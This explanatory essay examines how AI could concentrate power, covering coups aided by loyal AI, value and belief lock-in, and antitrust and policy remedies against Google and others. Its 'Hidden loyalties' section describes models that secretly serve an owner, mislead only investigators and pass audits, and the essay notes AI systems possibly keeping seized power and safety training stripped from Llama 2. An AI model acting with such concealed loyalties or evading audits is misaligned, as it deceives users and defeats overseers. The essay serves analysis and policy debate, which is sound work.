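Large projects have always needed many people's cooperation. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Workers can strike, and officials can quietly disobey, as the French censor Malesherbes did over the *Encyclopédie*. If AI systems did the same work, the people in charge could do without that cooperation.

Stead and Hobbs also apply this to people near the top. Heads of state have depended on generals and senior officials, and chief executives on their boards. Suppose a ruler depends on ten people, each with an independent 2 percent chance per decade of removing him. The chance that at least one succeeds in a decade is 18 percent. If loyal AI systems replace nine of them, the chance falls to 2 percent.

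The best available evidence comes from states funded largely by oil, which depend less on taxpayers. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that oil provides roughly 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway is the only democracy among them. Its institutions may have survived because they were strong before the oil came, or because the government still needs other revenue. If the second explanation is right, a democracy that got nearly all its revenue from AI companies would be less likely to survive than Norway's, however strong its institutions were.

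Very small groups have seized governments without AI. About 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene. A small force may therefore be enough to take power, but it may not be enough to keep it, as Dahomey had another coup in 1969.

Armies usually adopt new technology slowly, which would give opponents time to react, but Hadshar argues that competition between states can speed up adoption. She adds that an army that delays for years and then hurries will have had little practice in checking AI systems. She also thinks the value of some human labour could rise before it falls, because AI may automate office work before manual work. Manual workers would then have more bargaining power for a time, which they could use to press for stronger institutions.

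Political rights could lose their force without anyone abolishing them. Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections, but in which party officials choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems and the candidates compete mainly over the size of state handouts. A few rich people decide foreign policy and investment. Redistribution might leave most people in this scenario materially better off than before, but she worries that people who live on state payments can't withhold their labour if the state mistreats them.

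*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a similar loss of human influence. 80,000 Hours distinguishes this loss from extreme power concentration because the power may end up with AI systems instead of a few people, and because nobody needs to seize it.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a *hidden loyalty* if it seems to work as intended but secretly serves a particular person or group. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group could use AI to seize power. Hadshar describes a chief executive who has a company's models build such a loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after. If the government and the army later buy those models, the executive could order the models to ignore certain commands. A head of state could do something similar openly, by having official systems trained to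 obey him personally instead of the law.

Such systems could also influence what people know. An assistant with a hidden loyalty might answer nearly every question fairly and mislead only the officials investigating its owner, so researchers who compared thousands of ordinary answers would find nothing wrong.

The plan could fail when a loyalty has to pass from one generation of models to the next. If it has a 90 percent chance of passing undetected each time, it has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten generations. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers have trained models with hidden aims, but these have been basic and easy to detect. Auditors can search the training data, test the model in many situations and examine its internal workings. But the company may not give them enough access, and if it is far ahead of its competitors, its own suspect models may be the only ones good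 enough to help with the audit. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post, notes that there has been little empirical work on AI-enabled coups.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to take over a country and then hand it to them, with few humans available to keep those systems under control. Fear of losing control might deter a careful plotter. But if someone went ahead anyway, the AI systems might keep the power, and ordinary citizens would be no better off.

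### Goals that outlive their authors

Dictators die and their successors often change course, but an AI system could preserve a leader's aims and go on applying them. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to record detailed goals exactly and to run institutions that pursue them for millions of years. AGI usually means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. By Riedel's definition, values are locked in if a single agency makes the highest-level decisions in the world and its values never change.

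Hardware wears out, but this is a weak objection as far as storage is concerned. Suppose each copy of a set of goals has a 1 percent chance of damage in a year, and software restores any damaged copy from the majority at the end of the year. With three independent copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies, the chance is about one in 100,000. A shared software fault or a deliberate attack could still corrupt all of them together.

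A government that ran on AI would regularly need to replace its chips, so it would depend on lithography machines, chip plants, refined metals and electricity. As long as other countries controlled any of these, they could refuse to supply it. The government could keep running on old chips for a few years, but not for centuries unless it built its own supply chain.

Exact goals also need interpretation. An AI system instructed to promote accurate history would still have to decide how to treat an event that happens 200 years later. Scholars in China disagreed about the classics for centuries even though the official commentaries stayed the same. An AI system might interpret its goals more consistently than people do, but nobody has run one for even a few decades.

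Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, admits that this idea has little support. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists it as a weakness of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Losing the means to notice

People can't use the other ways of reversing this power if they don't notice that they need them. For example, if a regime would face a 20 percent chance of reversal per decade with a fully informed public, that chance falls to 2 percent when the public has only a one-in-ten chance of finding out what is happening. Control over how knowledge is organised could therefore help a regime last even if it couldn't establish one on its own.

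80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented merger between two AI companies. When people ask whether the merger is a good idea, their AI assistants, which run on the two companies' models, argue persuasively that it serves the national interest. Nobody has to suppress criticism, because most people hear about the merger through systems that favour it.

Hadshar thinks journalists and judges may matter more here than the general public. If events move too fast for these two groups to follow unaided, they may have to let AI systems decide what deserves their attention. She also expects the best models to stay with rich companies and governments, so a newspaper investigating a company would have weaker tools than the company does.

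Hadshar accepts that the same technology could improve matters by making fact-checking easier, and that crude manipulation might drive people away from AI assistants. 80,000 Hours admits that some of the ways it lists in which AI could damage public understanding may never become serious problems.

### How a false belief could reinforce itself

A society might also lose the ability to correct its mistakes even when no one is manipulating it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which models learn from what people write, people adopt some ideas from the models' output, and later models learn from those people. If people and models each treat the other as an independent source, both count the same evidence repeatedly.

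In their mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity, for instance how often a medicine causes a side effect. Everyone regularly makes their own measurement, which contains random error. They also see an AI system's estimate, which the system has formed partly from their own reports. Each participant weights the estimates by how much confidence lies behind them. Confidence here means *precision*, or one divided by the variance of an estimate. A participant's confidence at the next step is:

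q(next) = p + sum of (w × q of each trusted source)

where p is the confidence that comes from the person's own measurements and w is how far they trust a source. A weight of 1 means that they treat the source as being as reliable as it claims, and 0 means that they ignore it.

Suppose one AI system serves N − 1 people who don't talk to one another. The system gives each person's report a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's answer a weight of λ₂. When confidence goes from the people to the system and back again, it is multiplied by:

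(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Qiu and colleagues prove that if this number is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the estimates almost certainly settle on something false, and everyone becomes increasingly confident in it.

With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the effect of repeated evidence is multiplied by 0.25 each round, so it fades. With weights of 0.15, it is multiplied by 2.25, and after ten rounds confidence from the first measurements has grown more than 3,000-fold. Confidence from new measurements grows only in proportion to time, so it can't catch up, and random errors in the early measurements determine what everyone believes. If people had relied only on their own measurements, they would all have eventually reached the right answer.

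Qiu and colleagues describe this condition as relatively weak, because with 100 users the weights only need to exceed 0.1. But that assumes the system adds up the reports as if each were independent evidence. If it averaged them instead, so that λ₁ was 1/(N − 1), the number would equal λ₂ however many users there were, and the loop would amplify an error only if people trusted the system more than themselves. The model also leaves out conversations between people and any evidence the system gets from elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources of AI capability counteract lock-in.

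The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small OpenAI model played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's views and announced a summary. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted the authority and revised their opinions. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one end of the scale, and repeated runs gave similar results. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics, whereas real people might argue with the authority or read something else.

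### Evidence from chat records

For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had through a site offering free access to ChatGPT's models. After removing messages that looked automated, they used a language model to extract the concepts in the rest and sorted these into a tree, with general subjects at the top and specific ones at the ends of the branches. To measure diversity, they repeatedly picked two concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and A is the average of T divided by the size of that branch, diversity is:

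1 − log A / log T

A score of 1 means the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means they are identical. With about 5.4 million concepts, an A of 100 gives a score of 0.70.

The main test measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, this diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since most other influences would change gradually. Diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could examine, though some other measures gave weaker or contrary results for one of the three switches. In a separate analysis of the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed towards lower diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant.

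These results are consistent with the loop, but they don't show that it exists. Diversity might have fallen because a new version was better at certain tasks and so attracted more similar questions. The records show what people wrote about, not what they believed, and users could discuss fewer subjects without becoming wrong about any of them. OpenAI may never have trained a model on these conversations. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity fell. They would like developers to run randomised experiments on their own users.

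### Ways back

Hadshar gives two reasons why a few people might gain permanent rule even though almost nobody, including most of today's rich and powerful, would choose to live under it. Events might move too quickly for opponents to organise, or opponents might not understand what was happening. She adds that AI companies and governments already compete for dominance, even though most of them would be worse off if someone else won.

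Rival states are a stronger obstacle to making this power irreversible. Military defeat helped to end China's examination system, and a regime with no foreign rivals could not end that way. As long as the United States and China both have advanced AI, neither can easily control the whole world's knowledge, though each could still control what its own citizens know. No existing technology lets states make commitments they can never break, but 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might. One state could then use threats to make the others recognise its regime permanently.

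Open-weight models give people another way to escape this power, because their developers can't recall the copies. A newspaper could keep an old model and compare its answers with those of the assistant everyone uses. But open-weight models lag the best closed models by some months, which could matter a great deal to someone resisting a government whose AI was improving every week.

Even complete dependence on AI wouldn't prove that the dependence was permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. They argue that each step towards a permanent loss of control needs its own evidence. Suppose a whole country gets its news from one assistant. If the country's newspapers and archives still exist, a court could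 break up the company that runs the assistant, and a competitor could build a new one from the original sources. If the newspapers and archives have closed, the competitor might have little to build from except the old assistant's answers.

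## What could keep this power divided, and at what cost?

Governments have done more to stop Google from extending its control of search into AI than to limit what any assistant says. By late 2026 the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had ordered Google to open some of its data or services to others, but most of the orders had changed little in practice. There are also proposals to increase the supply of computers and models outside the large companies, reveal when an assistant's answers are being steered, or help people check answers and switch assistants.

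| Remedy | Link it would weaken | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US search judgment | Control passes between layers | In force, but data sharing delayed and appeals pending |
| EU orders on Android and search data | Control passes between layers | Adopted in July, under appeal |
| UK rules on publishers and ranking | Control passes between layers; correction fails | Due to take effect in December |
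| Public computers, public models, open weights | Layers are concentrated | Public budgets tiny beside private ones |
| Published instructions, slant tests, audits | Owners can steer answers | Mostly voluntary |
| Choice screens, portability, source tracing | People rely on the answers; correction fails | Choice screens disappointing, the rest at an early stage |

None of these acts directly on the fifth link, that beliefs follow answers.

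### The Google search judgment

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution deals. Chatbots became a serious threat to search engines before he decided on remedies. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), he explains that he extended the remedies to chatbots partly to keep Google from carrying its dominance over into AI.

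Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, according to the Department of Justice. It must give qualified competitors information about its search index and some data on users' behaviour, and offer them its search results and text advertisements. To qualify, a company has to meet security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to national security and show that it plans to compete. It must requalify every year. The rules cover AI products if one of their main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics.

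The judge refused to order the sale of Chrome or to require choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine from a list. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that the judge also rejected a plan for a possible later sale of Android. Google can still pay Apple for default placement, because the judge expected that banning all such payments would harm third parties. The judgment does not address the content of Google's AI answers.

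The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but in May Google still didn't have to hand over any data. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026), the technical committee overseeing the remedies hadn't settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the test for who counts as a competitor. Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 October the judge expressed concern about the continuing delay.

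Both sides have appealed. Google wants the whole ruling overturned, or at least wants AI companies denied access to its data. It argues that they are doing extremely well without it, and the success of ChatGPT gives this argument some force. The federal government asked in July for an end to Google's payments to be the default search engine, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that sued alongside it say Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

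How much the judgment helps other assistants may depend on whether they can use Google's results to write answers. Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* that in November the technical committee told the judge that Google could syndicate results to AI companies while blocking their use in retrieval, also called *grounding*. On those terms, an assistant could show its users Google's links but couldn't write an answer from them. Syndication also spreads Google's ranking, so users might have more companies to choose from but still see the same sources at the top.

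American publishers have had less success on their own. A federal judge dismissed the antitrust suits that Penske Media and the education company Chegg had brought over Google's AI search, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). Courts have also been reluctant to break Google up. In September 2026 another judge declined to make it sell its advertising exchange and instead imposed conduct rules with six years of oversight (The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*, 2026).

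### European orders on phones and search data

The European Commission mostly relies on the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for a few very large platforms. On 16 July 2026 it issued two binding decisions, one of which requires Google to give eligible competitors access to voice activation on Android phones and to the permissions assistants need to act in other apps (Euronews, *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services*, 2026). Competing assistants have had trouble getting this access, while Gemini is deeply integrated with Android, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026).

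The other decision requires Google to share anonymised records of searches, clicks, views and result positions at prices that reflect its costs. Search Engine Journal's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* explains that a chatbot with a search function can qualify if it has at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, passes security checks and an independent audit, and has either two years of operation or enough investment. Recipients may use the data for grounding, but not to train general AI models or copy Google's results. Google does not have to share its ranking algorithms, and it withholds rare or lengthy queries to protect privacy. Withholding these queries probably makes the data less useful to assistants, since people tend to ask them longer questions than they type into a search box.

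Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul both decisions and to grant interim relief in the meantime.

A week later, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) found that Google ranks its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favourably than other companies'. The fine was €460 million, or 0.13 percent of Alphabet's annual turnover, according to *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026). The finding doesn't cover AI Overviews, the feature with the most influence on what people read.

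The European Commission opened an investigation on 9 December 2025 into Google's use of web pages and YouTube videos for AI, but it has not yet ordered anything about publishers' content. The European Publishers Council filed a complaint in February 2026, arguing that publishers can't refuse AI use without losing search visibility they depend on (Greatreporter's *European Publishers Council files formal antitrust complaint against Google over AI Overviews*, 2026). In September the Commission was asking publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026).

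### British rules for publishers and ranking

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has gone further. Its *Publisher CR Notice* requires Google to let publishers withhold pages collected for search from both training and grounding, in search and in separate products such as Gemini. Google may not lower a publisher's ordinary search ranking for refusing, or get around a refusal by acquiring the same content elsewhere. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how people engage with their material in AI features. Most of these rules take effect on 3 December 2026, and control over individual pages follows three months later. The rules apply only to what people in the UK see, although Google said it would offer its new opt-out worldwide after a British pilot (LBC's *Google must allow publishers to opt out of AI search results*).

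Google still doesn't have to pay publishers for their content. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) aims to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and leaves measures on a "fair exchange of value" for later, if they prove necessary. The CMA also saw no convincing case yet for more detailed controls, though several publishers wanted separate choices for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The ban on acquiring the same content elsewhere probably doesn't cover pages that paraphrase it.

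A second British rule comes closer to limiting steering. From 17 December, the CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice* requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective criteria, including the results it shows inside AI features. Google can't consider whether a site advertises with it or has opted out of AI, and it must apply the same criteria to its own services, except for up to six months for new features. It must announce a ranking change 30 business days ahead if site owners could respond to it. The rule doesn't cover paid results or what a model writes about the sources shown. An objective criterion can also favour one side. For example, a preference for free pages would favour state media over paywalled newspapers.

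### Public computers and open models

Competition law can make a company share what it has, but it doesn't produce models for languages that no company finds profitable. Governments can pay for those models themselves. In January 2023 a US federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on shared computing for AI research. The pilot that followed in 2024 depended partly on computing time donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matched an Nvidia H100, the five together would have less than a third of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

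Stanger wants civil society to build a network of small AI systems, starting with public libraries. In her example, a county historical society runs a system that draws on its own deeds, newspapers and recorded interviews. Every answer cites the box and folder it came from, and when a resident corrects the date of a photograph, the correction goes into the archive. The system shuts down after three years unless the society's board renews it. She compares the costs with the $700 billion that the largest cloud companies were expected to spend on infrastructure in 2026.

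| Proposal | Total cost | Average per year | Share of $700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| US research computing (2023) | $2.6 billion over six years | $0.4 billion | 0.06% |
| Stanger's first 100 to 150 institutions | $1–1.5 billion over three years | $0.3–0.5 billion | 0.05–0.07% |
| Stanger's full network | $50–75 billion over five years | $10–15 billion | 1.4–2.1% |

Stanger's figures are her own estimates, and she thinks philanthropy could pay for the first stage. The comparison makes the libraries look weaker than they would be, because a system that answers from county records doesn't need to match the best model. Such a network would mainly help with the sixth link, by preserving local records and keeping people who can correct them. But most libraries would still depend on an open-weight model made by someone else.

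A few public bodies have trained models from scratch. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, including its parameters, training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data. They also excluded old copies of pages that websites now close to AI crawlers, which few developers do. Training used about 4,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a quarter of a percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of that year. Apertus trailed the leading models, but it shows that a small country can produce a usable model whose sources outsiders can inspect.

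Anyone can copy an open model for almost nothing, but running it takes chips. The memory needed just to hold a model is:

number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Open weights remove the developer's power to withhold a model, but Nvidia and TSMC keep most of their power over its large-scale use. Stanger reports that in May 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft announced laptops that could run a model with 120 billion parameters, which takes up 60 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. At the same precision, a model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes, or at least seven accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Serving a whole country would take many thousands of accelerators, and training a successor would take more. Stanger adds that a home computer gives its owner little independence if the vendor can still change what its AI agent may do.

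### Exposing what owners change

Some developers publish the standing instructions they give their models. Anthropic has released system prompts for its Claude app since 2024, xAI began doing so after the South Africa incident, and OpenAI publishes a document on how its models should behave. Journalists can test a model against its published rules. But training can also produce behaviour that no prompt mentions, as when Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions.

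A company could also publish one prompt and use another. Apple has partly solved this problem for its private cloud service. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software its servers run, and an iPhone sends data only to servers that can prove they are running listed software. Stanger wants AI companies to offer similar proof without reading users' conversations. Such proof would confirm which model and prompt a server was using, but not whether the model was fair.

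Independent tests would have to look for slant directly, which is harder across many subjects. If researchers check 200 subjects at the usual 5 percent significance level, they should expect about ten false alarms even if the assistant is fair. At that level, they would need about 780 comparisons per subject to detect a recommendation rate of 55 percent where 50 percent would be fair. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent would raise this to about 2,000 per subject, or 400,000 questions for each assistant. A public body could afford to do this every month, but it would have to disguise its questions as ordinary use so that a dishonest developer couldn't answer the testers differently.

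Hidden loyalties need a different kind of audit. Suppose a model acts against its users in only one conversation in a million. Testers would have to try about three million conversations at random for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, and they might not recognise it. Access to the model's training helps much more. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and challenged four teams to identify it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. But the aim was simple, and all four teams knew there was something to find. In late 2026 no law gave outside auditors a general right to this kind of access.

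Openness also has drawbacks, since detailed ranking rules would help people who write propaganda for models to find. In 2024 Taiwan's government asked a representative group of 447 citizens how platforms should deal with fraudulent AI-generated advertisements. Stanger reports that support for compulsory transparency about algorithms fell by 27.5 points after they discussed the trade-offs, while nearly nine in ten backed a duty to detect and label AI-generated content.

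### Making it easier to leave and to check

A choice screen costs a regulator little, but people tend to pick the name they know. KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, told the CMA that most studies found choice screens alone had failed to change European markets. The CMA consulted on a new user-choice rule for Google in September 2026 and had not announced a decision when it published the responses in late October (CMA's *Google's general search services*, 2026).

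Portability deals with a different obstacle, the history an assistant builds up about its user. Stanger compares it to keeping a phone number when changing carriers, and considers it the promise that makes her other proposals enforceable, because people who can't leave have no way to insist on them. In Britain, the CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) makes Google provide free tools to move a person's search data to a company of their choice, but it doesn't cover conversations with ChatGPT. EU privacy law lets people take the personal data they have provided, but generally not what a company has inferred from it, which may be what makes an assistant useful. Moving this history also gives a second company a record of the user's illnesses and worries, and it divides power only if people move to different providers.

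Other tools would help people judge what they read. Hadshar (2026), in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration*, describes software that traces a claim to its source, highlights manipulative wording or records how often a speaker has been right. She notes that control of information has historically played a large part in coups and in the decline of democracies. If people understood their own interests, she argues, a would-be autocrat would find it hard to win a majority, and courts and legislatures would be more willing to resist. A few users may be enough, such as journalists who search public records with automated tools. People can also build these tools without new laws or changes to AI companies' policies, so the tools might still work if both of those routes failed.

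Hadshar wrote this note in half an hour and deliberately gave only the case in favour. She concedes that a powerful enough executive could ignore public opinion, or collude with private companies against it. She also concedes that the wrong people could use some of the tools. She cites one study in which attacks on free expression usually came first when democracies declined, but also Levitsky and Ziblatt, who think would-be autocrats begin by capturing courts and law enforcement. If they are right, better information might arrive too late.

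The largest difficulty with source-tracing tools may be getting people to use them. Few people click through from an AI answer to its sources, even when it links to them. Many of the tools would also run on models from the same companies whose answers they check. The tools look most promising for editors, judges and researchers, who are paid to check things and could use several models.

### Dispersal and danger

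A capable model can help its user write malicious software or, at worst, make a biological weapon. Giving more people control of such models makes it harder for anyone to dominate the rest, and easier for somebody to cause a disaster. Suppose n independent organisations each have a model that powerful. If each has a small chance p of causing a disaster, and the chance that one comes to dominate is d divided by n, the total risk is roughly:

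n × p + d/n

The total risk is lowest when n equals the square root of d/p. If d is 10 percent and p is one in 10,000, the best number is about 32, with a total risk of 0.6 percent. One organisation would bring a 10 percent risk, nearly all of it from domination, while 10,000 would bring a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster (by exact calculation). If each holder were ten times as dangerous, the best number would fall to ten. Nobody knows either probability, and the formula treats the two outcomes as equally bad. But it shows why the best number could lie somewhere between one developer and everyone. Publishing a model's parameters doesn't offer that middle option, because no one can then limit how many people copy them.

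The best argument for restricting the release of models is that a published model can't be withdrawn if someone discovers that it is dangerous, whereas a company can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Other people can also remove a published model's safeguards. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. Stanger, who wants power spread widely, agrees that no company can responsibly help someone make a pathogen without first checking who they are.

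The best argument for spreading models is that restriction requires someone to decide who gets access, and whoever decides then holds the power that people feared. A government could license three loyal developers and use their systems against its critics, who would have nothing comparable. Outsiders couldn't inspect the models properly, and officials could cite safety to refuse anyone who asked. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its most capable model from the public and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger thinks this may have been responsible, but objects that one company made the decision alone.

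The conflict is less severe for knowledge than for AI in general. A library can answer questions about blood pressure or the town council without a model that can break into computers, so a society could spread ordinary models widely and restrict the most dangerous ones. Stanger proposes something like this, with identity checks for dangerous capabilities and open access to the rest. Identity checks work for models on a company's servers, but not for downloaded ones, which anyone can use without showing identification. Ordinary models may also be able to do what only restricted models could do a year or two earlier.

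Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of pre-training. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that small models trained without texts on biological threats were hard to teach that material later, and otherwise worked about as well as models trained with it. The models could still use such information if somebody supplied it, and the method may not work for hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Another compromise is to give legislatures, courts, auditors and newspapers access to the best systems without publishing the systems themselves. *AI-enabled coups* recommends sharing capabilities among several independent parties in this way, so that no small group has sole access.

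A third approach is to accept that there will be only a few leading developers and put them under shared oversight. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates US stockbrokers. Developers would submit models for tests of cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, and models would eventually have to pass before being released in the United States. The US government already has a voluntary scheme in which developers give it up to 30 days of early access to models, but the tests are classified.

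Stanger considers the Hassabis plan much better than case-by-case intervention, but she expects the companies to limit what their overseer can do. Facebook set up an independent board to review its content decisions, with funding that eventually passed $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the company's speech rules without consulting the board. She also points out that a model could pass every test while its users still couldn't leave or see what it was running. The tests Hassabis proposes don't cover political slant or favouritism towards the owner, though a standards body could add tests for both.

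Competition law may also make it harder for companies to agree on common limits. The Legal 500 reports a new lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress, so companies that make such agreements may need explicit legal protection. Public funding would make an oversight body less dependent on the companies, but would also give the government that pays for it influence over every developer at once.
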